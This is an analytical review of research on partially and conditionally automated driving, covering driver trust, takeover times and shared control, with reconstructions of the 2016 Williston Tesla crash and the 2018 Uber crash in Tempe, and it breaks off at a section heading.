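On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In *Driver error or designer error* (2018), Banks, Plant and Stanton use the crash to ask why a driver might stop supervising a car he knows he must supervise.

In the perceptual cycle, a model that the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976, past experience gives people organized expectations, called schemata. These guide what people do, including where they look. What they see then confirms or revises those expectations, which guide where they look next. A driver who has often met queues at a certain exit looks for brake lights there. If she finds the road clear for a month, she starts looking later.

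Automation can keep this cycle from correcting a driver's mistaken expectations. A driver who expects the car to brake has less reason to look ahead. If she looks ahead less, she sees fewer of the moments when the car reacts late or misses something, so she has less evidence that her expectation is wrong.

At Williston, the cycle should have worked as follows. The Autopilot icon turns from gray to blue, so the driver knows that the car is steering and that he must now monitor it. He notices a truck about to cross. He checks the display to see whether the car has detected the truck and started to slow down. He sees that it has done neither, so he brakes.

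The car's data show that Autopilot was on for about 37 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It gave seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a tone, and then detected his hands for one to three seconds at a time. About two minutes before the crash, the driver set the speed to 74 miles per hour. For the last 95 seconds, in which the car covered nearly two miles, its sensors detected no vehicle ahead. The automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver took no evasive action.

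Banks and colleagues report speculation that the sensors could not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, or that the software misclassified it as an overhead sign. Both the car and the driver missed the truck, so neither could make up for the other's failure.

The warnings were also much rarer than Banks and colleagues' description of the system implies. They write that a visual warning came after 60 seconds of inactivity, so 37 minutes of almost entirely hands-free driving should have produced well over 20 warnings rather than seven. The car seems to have allowed longer hands-free spells on parts of the trip, although they don't discuss this. This matters to their argument because a driver who goes several minutes without a reminder has more reason to think that the car can drive without him.

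### Driver error or designer error

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, found no design defect that could have caused the crash. Banks and colleagues report that the agency attributed the crash to human error and a long distraction. They object that this describes the failure without explaining it. Following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, they treat "human error" as the start of an investigation, which should establish why the driver's behavior made sense to him at the time.

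Their own explanation is "designer error", a term from Alphonse Chapanis, who studied Second World War pilots who retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. They argue that Autopilot worked well enough for long enough that its driver came to believe he could stop watching, and that its design then allowed him to do so. Marketing may have added to the misunderstanding by overstating what such systems could do. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, later criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for how the car checked whether they were engaged. After the crash, Tesla changed the system so that a driver who did not respond adequately to warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

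A simple misunderstanding also seems unlikely. The driver had used the car for about nine months and had publicly tested what Autopilot could do. On the day of the crash, the car had prompted him seven times to hold the wheel, so he must have known the rule, even if he didn't understand the reason for it. In Lee and See's terms, he had plenty of evidence of Autopilot's performance but may have known much less about its process, such as how it detected other vehicles, and its purpose, such as which roads it was meant for.

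This remains a guess, as does much of Banks and colleagues' reconstruction. Nobody could ask the driver what he expected, and the data do not show where he was looking. Banks and colleagues accept that their diagrams are subjective and cannot be validated. The perceptual cycle is also flexible enough to fit almost any crash in which a driver fails to react, so its fit here is weak evidence that a wrong expectation caused this one.

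Driver error and designer error can both contribute to the same crash. The driver had a duty to watch the road, and his failure to do so could have helped cause the crash even if the design made that failure likely. Banks and colleagues come close to this position when they describe driver error as a consequence of designer error. Their practical addition to the regulator's finding is that blaming the driver does not help the next one, who will have the same car and the same long stretches of uneventful road.

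### Looking at a hazard and still hitting it

The Williston data cannot show whether a driver never saw the truck or saw it and expected the car to brake. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) separated these possibilities on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each spent 30 minutes at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that steered itself almost flawlessly behind another car, mostly at 70 kilometers per hour. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle earlier, from a curve 14 seconds before reaching it.

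Victor and colleagues ran three experiments, with more instruction and stricter reminders each time:

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions and reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise; no reminders | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual; reminders to look at the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 3, first group | 30 | Training on the car's limits; reminders to look at the road | 7 hit the bag or the inflatable car |
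| 3, second group | 30 | The same, plus reminders to hold the wheel | 9 hit the bag or the inflatable car |

In the first experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely solved this problem. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for that long. Across the second and third experiments, drivers were looking at the road 93% of the time 10 to 15 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first.

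Of the 76 drivers who had to act for themselves, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The training in the third experiment had explicitly told drivers that the car would not detect objects in the road and had shown them videos of such situations. Seven of the nine people who crashed in the group with wheel reminders had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds. Crash rates did not differ significantly between conditions, but groups of 15 to 30 people are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from training or reminders.

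The drivers usually explained that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realized too late that it would not. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have named trust as the reason for a failure they could not otherwise explain. But the pattern fits the perceptual cycle, because the drivers looked and saw a hazard that they expected the car to deal with.

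Victor and colleagues write in summary that all 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, but their detailed results are more mixed. In the second experiment, the five drivers who crashed looked at the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle, so distraction may have contributed to some of these crashes.

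The setting may also have raised the crash rate. Some drivers said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object was probably harmless. People are presumably quicker to steer around a real car. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of the crash rate on a public road, but the experiment does show that a driver can have their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, the two usual tests of attention, and still fail to act.

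A newer study supports the same conclusion using a simulator instead of an inflatable car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compares how drivers respond to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Drivers began to brake or steer significantly later with partial automation than when driving manually, and had less time to spare. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and notes that it may be due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have come mostly between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

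### How trust changes with use

All of these drivers were new to the automation they were testing or had used it for less than an hour, whereas owners use it for months. Nkusi and colleagues describe four-week field trials on highways in which drivers became more likely over time to take their hands off the wheel and get distracted. The cars had systems from 2017, most of which checked for hands on the wheel rather than eyes on the road.

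Nkusi and colleagues used a simulator in Munich and a system that allowed hands-free driving but tracked the driver's gaze. It warned drivers who looked away for five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in any thirty. Forty-five people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. For 22 of them, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. The other 23 met five situations per drive that the system could not handle, such as heavy rain or a difficult left turn, and each time it gave them four seconds' notice to take over.

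Trust rose a little during most drives, slipped back between them, and was significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. The total time drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20%, probably because the warnings limited it. Single glances away seemed to become longer, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically. Drivers also looked at the instrument display less in the later drives than in the first. The display showed whether the automation was on, so a habit that guards against mode confusion weakened with practice.

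Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning. It did not react to a speed-limit sign and then to a construction barrier in its lane, while the display still showed that it was active. An attentive driver had nearly six seconds to respond. Of the 22 people who had only seen the system work perfectly, two hit the barrier and another six came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. Of the 23 who had already experienced its limits, one hit the barrier and another three came within 1.5 seconds. The second group also reacted sooner on average.

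Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering a system's limits calibrates trust. The result is promising, but their design makes it inconclusive. The groups took part in separate studies several months apart, and the second group already trusted the system significantly less before the first drive, when nobody had encountered a limit. Some of the difference in reaction times may therefore come from differences between the groups rather than from their experience with the system's limits.

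Trust can fall much faster than it grows. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people to rate their trust eight times per drive during simulated highway drives. The automation was at Level 3, so the drivers could watch videos, and the results may not carry over fully to partial automation. In one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust dropped by roughly a third after the first swerve, whether it came early or late in the drive. In the group with early swerves, trust had started to rise again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the drive ended.

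Quickly trusting the car again is reasonable if the fault has gone, but a driver usually cannot know that. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study had no explanation for the swerves and no reason to think they would not happen again. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Despite this warning, five of the 16 hit the bag. Either their trust had already recovered, or they had learned that the car could drift but not that it could fail to respond to an obstacle. In the second case, their distrust would have been highly specific, in Lee and See's terms, but directed at lane keeping rather than obstacle avoidance.

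People's reported trust in a system is an imperfect guide to how much they rely on it. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, both fell when the risk was obvious. In heavy rain, with a car that wobbled in its lane and a threat to their pay, drivers rated their trust at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in good weather. They also took over more often and looked at the video 27% of the time, down from 42%. But after the swerves, trust took longer to recover than to fall, while monitoring returned to normal as quickly as it had risen. For a while, drivers may have relied on the car about as much as before while reporting that they trusted it less. Ebinger and colleagues caution that they measured trust and gaze at different intervals, so they can't be sure the gap is real. Earlier studies they review disagree about whether drivers who report more trust monitor less.

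Circumstances can also directly change how much drivers rely on automation. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked in a simulator. Participants used it for less of the time in more complex traffic, which is reassuring. Doing mental arithmetic while driving made no significant difference to how much they used it, which is less reassuring because they had less attention to spare.

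### When automation frees attention

The case for partial automation is that a driver who doesn't have to steer or manage speed has more attention left for everything else. Evidence on mental workload, meaning how demanding a task feels or is measured to be, is divided. The editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy* describes two decades of studies in which automated driving reduced both workload and readiness to step in during an emergency. Kim, Revell and colleagues compared three Level 2 cars on real roads and found that workload was higher than in manual driving (*Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*). A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, which Halin and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving.

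These results may conflict because the studies asked drivers to do different jobs. Drivers who can leave the driving to a reliable machine have less to do, but those supervising an unfamiliar and imperfect one in real traffic have to check its steering instead of doing their own. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for people with experience of automation, or during long drives. If so, drivers have attention to spare in largely the same conditions that lead them to trust the automation more and supervise it less.

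Where drivers direct their freed attention also matters. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarizes research on hands-off Level 2 driving in which drivers scanned more widely, looked away from the center of the road more often and looked less often at areas critical to safety. Wider scanning could help a driver notice a cyclist at the roadside, but not if it replaces glances at those critical areas.

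Drivers in automated cars also tend to look farther ahead. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that they may do this to make up for uncertainty about where the car will go, rather than because they anticipate better. People who are steering know the car's path because they are directing it, while people who are not steering have to work it out by watching. On this account, drivers use some of the attention that automation frees to monitor the automation.

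The clearest benefit in these studies comes from automating less of the driving. In Halin and colleagues' simulator, drivers kept a steadier position in their lane when adaptive cruise control managed their speed. They chose when to use it, so they may have switched it on where steering was already easier. But Banks and colleagues recommended this arrangement after the Warwickshire drives. The car controls the speed, and the driver, who still has to steer, cannot stop watching the road for long.

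## Handing control back to the driver, or sharing it

Conditional automation (Level 3) frees drivers from supervising the car, which they do unreliably, but it creates a difficulty in the few seconds after a takeover request. Some researchers try to improve this handover with earlier or more informative requests. Others would avoid the abrupt change by having the driver and the automation share control.

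### From the request to a safe maneuver

Suppose the driver approaching the lane closure is in a Level 3 car and is reading a magazine. The car receives a message about the cones, which it cannot handle, and issues a takeover request. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request and realize what it means;
2. put down the magazine and look at the road;
3. take hold of the wheel, find the pedals and, in some cars, switch the automation off;
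4. understand the scene, including the closed lane, the van alongside and whether the van is gaining on her;
5. choose a maneuver, such as slowing down to merge behind the van, and carry it out.

These steps overlap, and the third can finish before the fourth has properly begun. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites an experiment in which drivers grabbed the wheel quickly while their awareness of the situation was still impaired. A driver can reach for the wheel as soon as she is asked, because it is always in the same place and she doesn't need to know anything about the traffic. Regaining awareness takes longer because she has to look at several things that have all moved since she last looked. One glance in the mirror shows her where the van is, but she has to keep looking, or look again, to see how fast it is coming.

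Researchers usually define takeover time as the time until the driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off, so it measures the third step and not the fourth. Some studies that Lu reviews report takeovers in about one second. Those drivers had control of the car but had time to learn very little about the road.

### How long drivers take to respond

Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reviewed 25 papers on takeovers and found an average response time of about three seconds. Most of these experiments staged emergencies, in which the request came only a few seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. Eriksson argues that most real takeovers will be routine. With a good map, a car can detect well in advance where the stretch of road on which it can drive itself will end, so the driver need not rush.

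Eriksson measured how long people take to switch between manual and automated driving when nothing is urgent, using 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator built around a Jaguar sedan. The car drove itself at 70 miles per hour on a three-lane highway in moderate traffic. Participants had no other task in one drive, and in another they read *National Geographic* whenever the automation was on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a computer-generated voice prompted them to resume control or give it back, which produced about 12 takeovers per drive. They switched modes using buttons on a tablet in the center console, and Eriksson told them to comply with the prompts only when they felt it was safe.

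At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 31 meters per second, so the response times correspond to these distances:

| Takeover | Not reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.98 s (62 m) | 3.18 s (99 m) |
| Median | 4.57 s (143 m) | 6.06 s (190 m) |
| Slowest | 25.75 s (806 m) | 20.99 s (657 m) |
| Spread of the middle half | 1.63 s (51 m) | 2.39 s (75 m) |

Reading added about a second and a half to the median takeover time and widened the spread. The slowest takeover, however, came from a driver who was not reading, and the car traveled half a mile before that driver responded. Such a delay is harmless if the car can keep driving itself for that long, but a car that gives seven seconds' notice travels only 219 meters before the driver must be in control. The median reader would have needed six of those seven seconds just to take control.

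These experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds' warning because of two early studies that Eriksson reviews. One concluded that drivers need at least seven seconds, and the other found that drivers given eight seconds did not differ significantly from people driving manually. Eriksson wants takeover requests to accommodate a wide range of response times rather than just the typical driver's, much as engineers usually design car interiors to fit everyone from a small woman to a large man. A car could also give a few extra seconds' warning when its driver monitoring system detects that the driver is looking away, but only if it can foresee the takeover, which it can't do in a sudden failure.

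The longest times in the table are not emergency response times, because Eriksson's drivers were free to wait for a good moment. Some of the delay was probably caution. In one of the studies Eriksson reviews, people given a 30-second warning took 8.7 seconds on average to respond, but 6.8 seconds after they had experienced an emergency takeover. With only two seconds' warning, they took 4.3 seconds, which was still too late.

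Drivers in Eriksson's experiment may also have responded faster than they would in ordinary use, because they knew that another request would come within 45 seconds. The owner of a Level 3 car might have been reading for an hour. Eriksson later compared the results with driving on real roads and concluded that the simulator was valid in relative terms, meaning that it can be used to identify what slows drivers down even if the exact times differ outside the laboratory.

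### Rebuilding awareness

Lu's experiments at Delft University of Technology measured the fourth step directly. In the first experiment, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. After each clip, they placed cars on a diagram to show where the other vehicles were and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with longer clips and leveled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. A car traveling at 70 miles per hour covers 219 to 376 meters in that time. Participants also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, and Lu suggests that they first worked out the overall pattern and then turned to individual cars.

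Drivers can know where the other cars are and still make a bad decision. In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop in their lane. They then had to brake, steer left, steer right or leave the automation in control. After watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. In the one-second clips, the hazard also kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the traffic behind them when they might have had to swerve.

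Lu's participants had an advantage over a real Level 3 driver because they were already looking at the screen when each clip began. A driver who is reading must first stop and look up at the road. But a clip on a monitor provides fewer cues than the view from a moving car, and participants didn't have to carry out the maneuver they chose. The study therefore supports the claim that gaining awareness takes longer than grabbing the wheel, but its 7 to 12 seconds are less reliable as a figure for engineers to build into a car.

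Lu's remedy is for the car to ask drivers to watch the road before it asks them to take over. In a driving simulator, 41 people approached pedestrian crossings in an automated car. In one version, the car issued this "monitoring request" 12 seconds before the crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. In the other version, drivers got only the takeover request. With the monitoring request, drivers looked at the road more, handled the takeover better, and reported less workload and more trust in the system.

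The comparison does not show how much asking in two stages helped, because the monitoring request also gave drivers about seven more seconds of warning. A single takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have worked as well, although it would have interrupted drivers at every crossing, including the empty ones. Monitoring requests also interrupt drivers at empty crossings, and drivers may stop looking up if most of the requests lead to nothing. The requests also require data on where trouble is likely. A map shows a crossing but not a truck that broke down a minute ago, unless someone has reported it.

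### Handover as a conversation between co-drivers

A driver who receives a takeover request learns that she must take control, but not what she has missed. In *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) looks for a fuller exchange in how people hand over work to each other. When shifts change in a hospital or control room, the person leaving explains what has happened and what to watch for, and the person arriving can ask questions. Clark reviewed handovers in high-risk shift work and identified 19 tools and techniques, including standard protocols, two-way, face-to-face talk, records of past events, training and preparation before the handover.

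The review draws on the theory of distributed situation awareness. Under this theory, the car needs to give the driver only the information that affects their next few decisions, such as which lane is closed and where the van is.

Clark then developed and tested a staged spoken handover at the University of Southampton. A simulator study reproduced the way people talk when they hand over to each other, and included conditions in which participants could talk freely and an analysis of open questions. It measured workload, usability, and how much the car's speed changed and how quickly it moved sideways after the handover. A second study combined spoken cues with visual displays and tracked where drivers looked. Clark also ran workshops in which learners, intermediate drivers and advanced drivers designed their own handovers, and finished with a test of an automated assistant called Steeri.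 Clark describes the assistant as experimentally validated and concludes that driver and assistant should exchange messages as co-drivers throughout a journey to raise awareness and calibrate trust.

The two-way exchange is the most valuable part of this idea. When one of Hutchins's pilots reads back a landing speed, the other can hear whether it is right. If an assistant asks the driver which lane is closed and she does not know, her answer shows that she is unaware of the closure, which sensors in the steering wheel cannot detect, and the car can keep control a little longer. The check depends on the questions, though, because a driver could read her speed correctly off the dashboard without having looked outside.

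The car also keeps moving while the assistant and driver talk. If the assistant asked four questions, and each question and its answer took five seconds, the car would travel 626 meters at 70 miles per hour before the driver took over. That is acceptable before an exit planned miles in advance, but a short, loud warning is better for an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected. The co-driver approach therefore suits the routine takeovers that Eriksson expects to be most common, but does little to help with emergencies.

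### Taking turns or driving together

These handovers are all forms of traded control, in which the driver and the car do the same task at different times. In shared control, they do it at the same time. In one common form, motors apply a gentle force to the steering wheel, toward the path calculated by the car's software, and the driver can follow or resist it. She stays involved in the steering throughout, so she never has to resume it after a period of not steering.

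Plebe, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed cognition for collaboration between human drivers and self-driving cars*, propose sharing control through decisions instead of forces. They compare this to horse riding, where the rider uses the reins to show the horse where to go, but the horse places its own feet and will usually refuse to run into a wall. In their design, the wheel and pedals influence what the driving software chooses to do instead of controlling the car directly, and the software then steers and controls the speed.

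The software first identifies the openings that the traffic offers, such as following the car ahead or moving into the left lane. Plebe and colleagues call these "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson for the possible actions that a person or animal perceives in its surroundings. For each opening *d*, the software scores every combination of a change in acceleration (*j*) and a rate of turning the steering (*r*) that the car could make next. The score, *s_d*(*j*, *r*), is the value of the best path that begins with that combination. A path scores well if the car is likely to stay within the opening and if it saves time without breaking the speed limit or making the ride uncomfortable. The overall score of a combination is its best weighted score across all openings:

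*s*(*j*, *r*) = max over *d* of [*w_d* × *s_d*(*j*, *r*)]

The software then carries out the combination with the highest overall score. The driver changes the weights. Turning the wheel left raises the weight *w_d* of openings on the left, and pressing the accelerator favors faster actions.

Suppose the software scores following the car ahead at 0.8 and overtaking it at 0.7 (the numbers are invented). Without input from the driver, the car follows. If the driver steers left and this multiplies the overtaking score by 1.3, the score rises to 0.91 and the car overtakes. If another vehicle is already passing on the left, there is no opening, so the software has no overtaking score to multiply and the driver's steering has no effect.

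Plebe and colleagues demonstrated this in five simulated tests. When the car was behind another traveling just under the speed limit, either steering left or pressing the accelerator made the software overtake. When it was behind two cars side by side at the same speed, steering left moved it into the left lane, although this gained it nothing, and pressing the accelerator had no effect because no faster option existed. When another car was overtaking on the left, the software ignored both inputs. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not whether ordinary drivers would understand it or drive more safely with it.

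The design also rests on a narrower idea of distributed cognition than Hutchins's. Plebe and colleagues use the term only for systems in which two intelligent partners achieve together what neither would alone, which excludes automatic emergency braking. They see distributed cognition as something engineers have to build. Hutchins uses the term to describe how almost any team works with its equipment, and he counts a booklet of speed cards as part of a cockpit's memory.

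### Adjusting the automation to the risk

A car could also change how much of the driving it does from moment to moment. In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose a Driver-Environment-Vehicle framework in which the car continually estimates three quantities, each from 0 to 1, and switches features on or off to keep the risk low. Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Environment complexity is the share the driver would need to drive safely in current conditions. Vehicle engagement is the share of the driving that the car's available automation could do.

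For a given level of complexity, Halin and colleagues define a cumulative deficit:

cumulative deficit = (1 − vehicle engagement) + (1 − driver involvement) − 1

The deficit simplifies to 1 minus the sum of vehicle engagement and driver involvement. If the car can supply 0.7 of what the driving requires and the driver 0.6, the deficit is −0.3, so they have resources to spare and can choose how to divide the work. If the driver becomes absorbed in a magazine and can supply only 0.2, the deficit becomes +0.1. Together they can no longer do the whole job, and the car should already be acting to prevent an accident, for example by coming to a safe stop.

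The car could let the driver do less in simple traffic but might need her to do more in complex traffic. Halin and colleagues would let drivers rest or disengage as long as this did not significantly raise the risk, and would try to regain their attention only when adjusting the automation was not enough. They expect gradual changes to be easier on the driver than a sudden handover.

The formula assumes that the two contributions fit together perfectly, as Halin and colleagues acknowledge. A driver and a car that can each do half the driving have a deficit of zero, but if both are good at keeping to the lane and neither is watching for pedestrians, part of the job is undone. The formula also has no term for time. Lu's results suggest that a driver who has just looked up may need another ten seconds before she can contribute her full share. Halin and colleagues present the framework as a direction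 for research and leave open how to measure the three quantities, turn them into an estimate of risk, and choose between traded and shared control. They cite a debate among Joost de Winter and colleagues, who concluded that whether shared control reduces risk depends on how complex the environment is.

### Who is driving when both are?

Traded control has one clear advantage over shared control, because a takeover request marks the moment when the driving changes hands. Drivers can learn what the request means, engineers can record it, and lawmakers can attach consequences to it, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. Shared control has no such moment. Suppose a driver using Plebe and colleagues' system nudges the wheel left, and the car pulls out and hits the van. The driver suggested the maneuver, but the software classified it as safe and carried it out, so one could plausibly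 argue that either was driving.

Plebe and colleagues answer that the driver and the software make decisions at different levels. The driver chooses the driving style, such as faster or more cautious, and the software is responsible for carrying out maneuvers safely. Under this division, the collision with the van is the software's failure, because it was responsible for checking the left lane.

This works as long as the software can refuse. But Plebe and colleagues describe a case in which refusing would be a mistake. A fallen tree blocks the road, and a person can see that the car could drive around it on the gravel, but the software does not recognize the gravel as drivable and would wait forever. They plan to add a "tight reins" mode, in which the software complies if the driver insists for long enough. The driver must then judge again whether the maneuver is safe, which brings back the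 blurred handover that the design was meant to avoid. This handover may even be harder to notice than a takeover request, since the driver would only be continuing what she was already doing.

Adaptive automation faces a similar objection. In the Warwickshire study, four of 12 drivers lost track of whether Autopilot was on, and a car that keeps adjusting its features would give them many more states to follow. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that existing cars cause mode confusion, and reply that drivers must be able to understand their role at all times, which they consider a matter of good interface design. They also argue that the official automation levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities, so keeping to a few fixed levels would not remove the confusion. Both points are reasonable, but the second only criticizes traded control. To defend adaptive automation,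 experiments would have to show that drivers can follow gradual changes better than sudden ones.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

By late 2026, the two carmakers that first sold Level 3 cars in Europe had retreated from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz left its system, Drive Pilot, out of the facelifted S-Class and the revised EQS, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is not offering its system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues. Stellantis announced in 2025 that its system was ready but never brought it to market, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

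The withdrawn Mercedes system could drive at up to 95 kilometers per hour and required the driver to be ready to take over "within a few seconds", according to Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. At that speed, a driver who took the median time for readers in Eriksson's experiment to respond would travel 160 meters before taking over. InsideEVs reports that in the United States the system cost $2,500 a year and worked only at up to 40 miles per hour, on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather. Drivers there were therefore paying to look away mainly in slow traffic. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes cited the difficulty of certifying such a system state by state.

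United Nations Regulation 157, which MarkLines reproduces, covers automated lane-keeping systems that do all the driving while they are active. It requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a takeover request, so the rules do not rely entirely on the driver's reaction time. The car must also switch off any film or game on its own screens as soon as it issues the request. This helps with the second step of a takeover, but not if the driver is looking at a magazine or a phone. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum permitted speed to 130 kilometers per hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, well above what Mercedes offered.

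Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, with one that works on more roads, including city streets, but requires the driver to watch throughout. Its customers therefore take on the supervising that Level 3 was supposed to spare them.

China is moving toward Level 3 more cautiously than its carmakers' announcements suggest. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for pilot projects in Beijing and Chongqing (TechNode, 2025). One pilot began with 46 cars from Deepal, a brand of state-owned Changan. Only certified drivers could operate them, at no more than 50 kilometers per hour, and consumers could not buy them (Caixin Global, 2025). Avatr, another Chinese brand, planned to launch models with a Level 3 highway system from Huawei in the second half of 2026 (China Services Info). A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4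 cars will take effect on July 1, 2027, and will cover remote assistance and how the car and its user interact (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

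## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

A company that wants to offer driverless rides usually first tests its cars with a person on board to correct them. That person must watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver does, even though the car is intended for Level 4. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car of this kind hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving test car.

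The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and video of the operator. The logs are detailed enough to compare what the car had recorded, what the operator could see and what the company had learned earlier but not acted on.

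### The last six seconds

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, and the car was traveling in the right lane at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator | Herzberg |
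|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected her | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console | Crossing |
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Looking down | About 10 feet from the median curb and 350 feet from the car |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down | Crossing |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | "Vehicle", first stationary, then traveling along the next lane | Looking down | Enters the lane next to the car's |
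| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down | Crossing |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | "Bicycle", first stationary, then traveling along the next lane | Looking down | Crossing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down | Entering the car's lane |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" in the car's path; identifies an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down | In the car's path |
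| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up | Looks over her shoulder at the car |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road | In the car's path |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator steers | Turns the wheel left | In the car's path |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's movement by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software changed Herzberg's class, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane and an unknown object to stay still, and none of these predictions had her walking into the car's path.

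The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them the same way.

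Uber had also limited what the system could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required unusually hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It then braked hard only if doing so within its limits would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

Besides the waiting period, the system had limits on its braking. It could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and could increase its braking by only 5 meters per second squared each second. It would therefore have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds were left before the impact. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had braked within these limits from that moment, it would probably still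 have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 miles per hour. With the faster increase in braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 miles per hour.

The system gave no alert when it began to hold back braking. When it did sound one, Vasquez had already been looking at the road for about 0.8 seconds. Earlier in the drive, the system had warned her that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. At that speed of response, she would have needed an alert more than four seconds before impact to stop in time. The system had not yet predicted a collision at that point, so it had no basis for an alert.

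Herzberg could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. The NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood strong evidence of impairment, but could not tell whether she misjudged the car's speed, failed to see it or expected it to brake. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A decorative brick path on the median looked like a walkway, although signs there prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

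### What the company could have known and done

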